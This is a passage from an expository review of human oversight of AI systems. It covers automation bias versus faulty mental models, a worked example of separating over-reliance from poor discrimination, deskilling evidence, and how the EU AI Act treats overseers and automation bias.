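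But the same experiment counts against a simple version of the process-model account. Drivers with training on the car's limits crashed about as often as those who had only read a manual. Perhaps their experience of the car overrode the training. But if we conclude that people kept their mistaken belief whenever informing them doesn't change their behavior, no result could count against the account.

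Several results favour automation bias over flawed process models as the explanation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability gives people no information about where an aid fails. A warning also helped Vicente and Matute's students, though it didn't tell them where the aid failed either.

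Skitka and colleagues nevertheless explained automation bias partly by what people believe about the machine. They attributed one of its two main kinds, missing events, to lapses in vigilance. They attributed the other, following wrong advice, to people ignoring other information and believing that the aid's judgement was better than their own.

Other results are hard to explain by automation bias. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI too little weight, while a general tendency to follow machines would have led them to give it too much. Automation bias also can't explain why telling people an AI's strengths and weaknesses can help them by making them rely on it more.

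None of these studies varied attention and knowledge separately while measuring beliefs in advance. Such an experiment would need four groups: reminders only, better information only, both, and neither. With a crash rate of 28%, each group would need about 130 drivers, compared with about 15 in Victor and colleagues' study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the rate.

### Following advice too often and following the wrong advice

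Experiments on AI advice usually combine two kinds of loss, one from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and one from failing to tell good advice from bad in particular cases. Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure them separately.

Their method compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose an overseer and an AI system disagree about 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 54 of the 60 routine cases but only 16 of the 40 unusual ones. The ideal decision-maker can tell routine cases from unusual ones but can't see which individual answers are right.

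| Policy | Times following the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it in routine cases only | 60 | 78 |
| Make the best choices while following it 80 times | 80 | 74 |
| Follow it in a random 80 cases | 80 | 62 |
| Follow it in a random 60 cases | 60 | 54 |
| Always follow it | 100 | 70 |

An overseer who follows the AI in 80 cases chosen at random gets 62 right, which is 16 fewer than the ideal. Four of those 16 are lost by following the AI too often, since even the best choice of 80 cases would give only 74 right. The other 12 are lost by following it in the wrong cases.

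Suppose a warning makes this overseer more sceptical but no better at telling the cases apart. They follow the AI 60 times, which is the right number, but their score falls to 54. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe a widely accepted rule that people should follow an AI about as often as it is right. In this example that means 70 times, but an overseer who picked those 70 at random would get 58 cases right, fewer than if they always followed the AI.

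The losses that Guo and colleagues' method measures, one from wrong overall reliance and one from poor discrimination, correspond only roughly to automation bias and flawed process models. An overseer may follow an AI too often because a salesperson exaggerated its accuracy, in which case a false belief causes the loss from wrong overall reliance. Another may know exactly which cases are risky but be too tired to notice when one comes up, and the measurements would show poor discrimination. Identifying the cause of either loss therefore requires a separate test.

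The method also needs a right answer for every case. But when an AI helps decide whom to hire or which family needs support, nobody may ever know which decision was right. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest judging the reasoning in such cases, for example by checking whether people took into account how common an outcome is.

### Objections to the process-model account

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism of complacency as an explanation also applies to false beliefs. If a driver doesn't brake, an investigator can always say that the driver expected the car to do it. Leveson warns that hindsight makes people misjudge how prominent a piece of information was at the time and assume that a bad outcome followed from bad decisions. She recommends asking why the action made sense to the person. This is fairer to operators, but it also leads the investigator to look for a belief that would make the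 action sensible.

Asking the people involved doesn't settle the matter. The pilots who remembered a sign of fire that never appeared probably weren't lying, and the Volvo drivers also rated their trust after the event. A false belief is a stronger explanation if there is evidence from before the accident that people held it, or evidence that missing feedback would have led them to it, as on the *Herald*.

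Mental models are also hard to measure. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) call the available measurement methods a challenge to their theory, which relies on mental models. They distinguish people who see an AI system as an advanced tool from those who see it as something like a teammate. Which view someone takes may depend on the person and on how humanlike the system seems. Someone who sees the system as a tool may attribute a disagreement with it to different data or methods, while someone who sees it as a teammate may feel unsupported.

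Trust questionnaires are an easy substitute, but Matthews and colleagues note that people's trust can differ from how much they rely on a system. Mikhaylova and colleagues cite experiments in which people became less confident after seeing an AI perform unreliably but followed its suggestions as often as before. It would be better to show overseers new cases and ask them to predict which ones the AI will get wrong. Even this tests what they can work out when asked, which may be more than they remember during a shift.

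Many oversight failures have little to do with beliefs about the AI. The *Herald*'s first officer, for example, was under pressure to keep to a schedule. A hospital may tell its radiologists to check every scan carefully and then give them more scans than they can check. Correcting anyone's process model would not reduce the pressure in either case.

Lost skill is another cause that the account does not cover. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

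If the doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas, a perfect understanding of the AI would not have helped them. Automation bias doesn't explain the drop either, because there was no AI output to follow. But the study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may have concentrated less without the AI.

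In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object more broadly to treating people as parts of a work system. They trace the habit to Newton and the French philosopher La Mettrie, who compared people to machines in 1747. Their criticism seems to apply to a diagram in which a person stores a model, receives feedback and issues commands, because the same diagram also describes a thermostat.

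Leveson would accept part of this. She criticises engineers for treating human error like the failure of a machine part, and writes that "operator behavior is a product of the environment in which it occurs". She draws on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen to argue that most decisions are sound given the time, budget and incentives people have. Safety therefore requires changing those pressures as well as improving displays.

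STAMP as a whole can therefore account for a rushed crew or a powerless overseer, so it can't fairly be accused of ignoring context. But because it includes beliefs, feedback, incentives, workload and culture, it can explain almost any accident, which makes it hard to use for predicting which of these factors will matter. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, attributes one accident to a combination of culture, faulty mental models and outdated systems. All three may well have contributed, but this explanation doesn't help an airline that has money to fix only one of them decide which to choose.

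### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act draws on both accounts. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Among other things, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, monitor it for problems and interpret its output correctly. These requirements concern the overseer's process model. The overseer must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, and be able to override or stop the system.

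The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council backed postponing them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act's clause on automation bias. As far as they know, it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other, although people can also be too reluctant to follow an algorithm, even one more accurate than they are. A provider that wants to be safe under Article 14 might design its system to make overseers doubt its output, and they would then reject good advice. This would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about.

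The Act also gives the duty to the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider can change the interface and the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides each overseer's workload and training and whether anyone holds them accountable. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that deployers would share the duty.

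Making people aware of a bias may not reduce it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent automation bias, though Vicente and Matute's warnings helped. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the clause as a duty to print a notice. They argue that because the Act requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that work.

A court would have trouble deciding whether an overseer had been biased. One bad decision proves little, since an unbiased person could have made it too. Repeating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive, so experts might look at records instead. If an overseer approved hundreds of recommendations within two seconds each, for example, that would suggest inattention. A false belief may be easier to trace to its source, because the court could compare what the provider told overseers about the system's limits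 with the provider's own test results.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which an AI system selects candidates for interviews, and its provider counts a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair under the provider's rule, but an overseer might reasonably judge it fair, and European courts have relied more on context than on such statistics. If the overseer lets the result stand, nobody can say for certain whether automation bias played a part.

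A provider can exempt a system in one of the listed areas from Article 14 by deciding that it is not high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. But a person who is supposed to review the output may simply follow it, which is the problem that Article 14 describes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming this exemption. They also want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty covers other biases and changes with the evidence.
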